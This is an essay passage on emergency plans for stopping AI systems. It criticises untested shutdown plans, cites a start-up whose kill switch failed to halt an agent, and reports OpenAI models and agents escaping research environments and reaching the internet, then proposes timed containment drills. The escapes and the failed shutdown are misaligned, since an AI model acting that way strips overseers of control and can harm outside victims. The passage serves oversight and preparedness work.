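Lee Clarke's criticism of "fantasy documents" applies strongly to the most extreme proposals. Nobody can rehearse shutting down a country's power supply to stop an AI, and nobody knows whether it would work. A written plan to do so could lead officials to believe that a dangerous model is safe enough to build because they could always switch it off. Shutdown can fail even in small systems; Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up whose "kill switch" did not stop an agent.

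OpenAI's experience is partly a warning that announcing a fix doesn't prove the problem is solved. In August the company said it was securing its research environments, but in September another model reached the internet. The company's own agents then found more ways out.

But the response to the second escape seems to have been better. In July, OpenAI learned what its agents had done from the victim's public announcement. In September, by its own account, it contained the incident itself and stopped training. Two incidents are too few to prove that the earlier work helped, and the second may have been easier to notice. Still, outsiders could measure how long a developer takes to detect an escape, and a plan that works should shorten that time.

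A government could test the less extreme plans in the same way. It could ask a developer to put a harmless program on rented computers without telling the response team where, then time how long the team took to find the program, reach the cloud company and have the program shut down. If the team failed because nobody answered the phone at night, that would be cheap to fix. The government could then repeat the test without warning to check whether the problem had been fixed.
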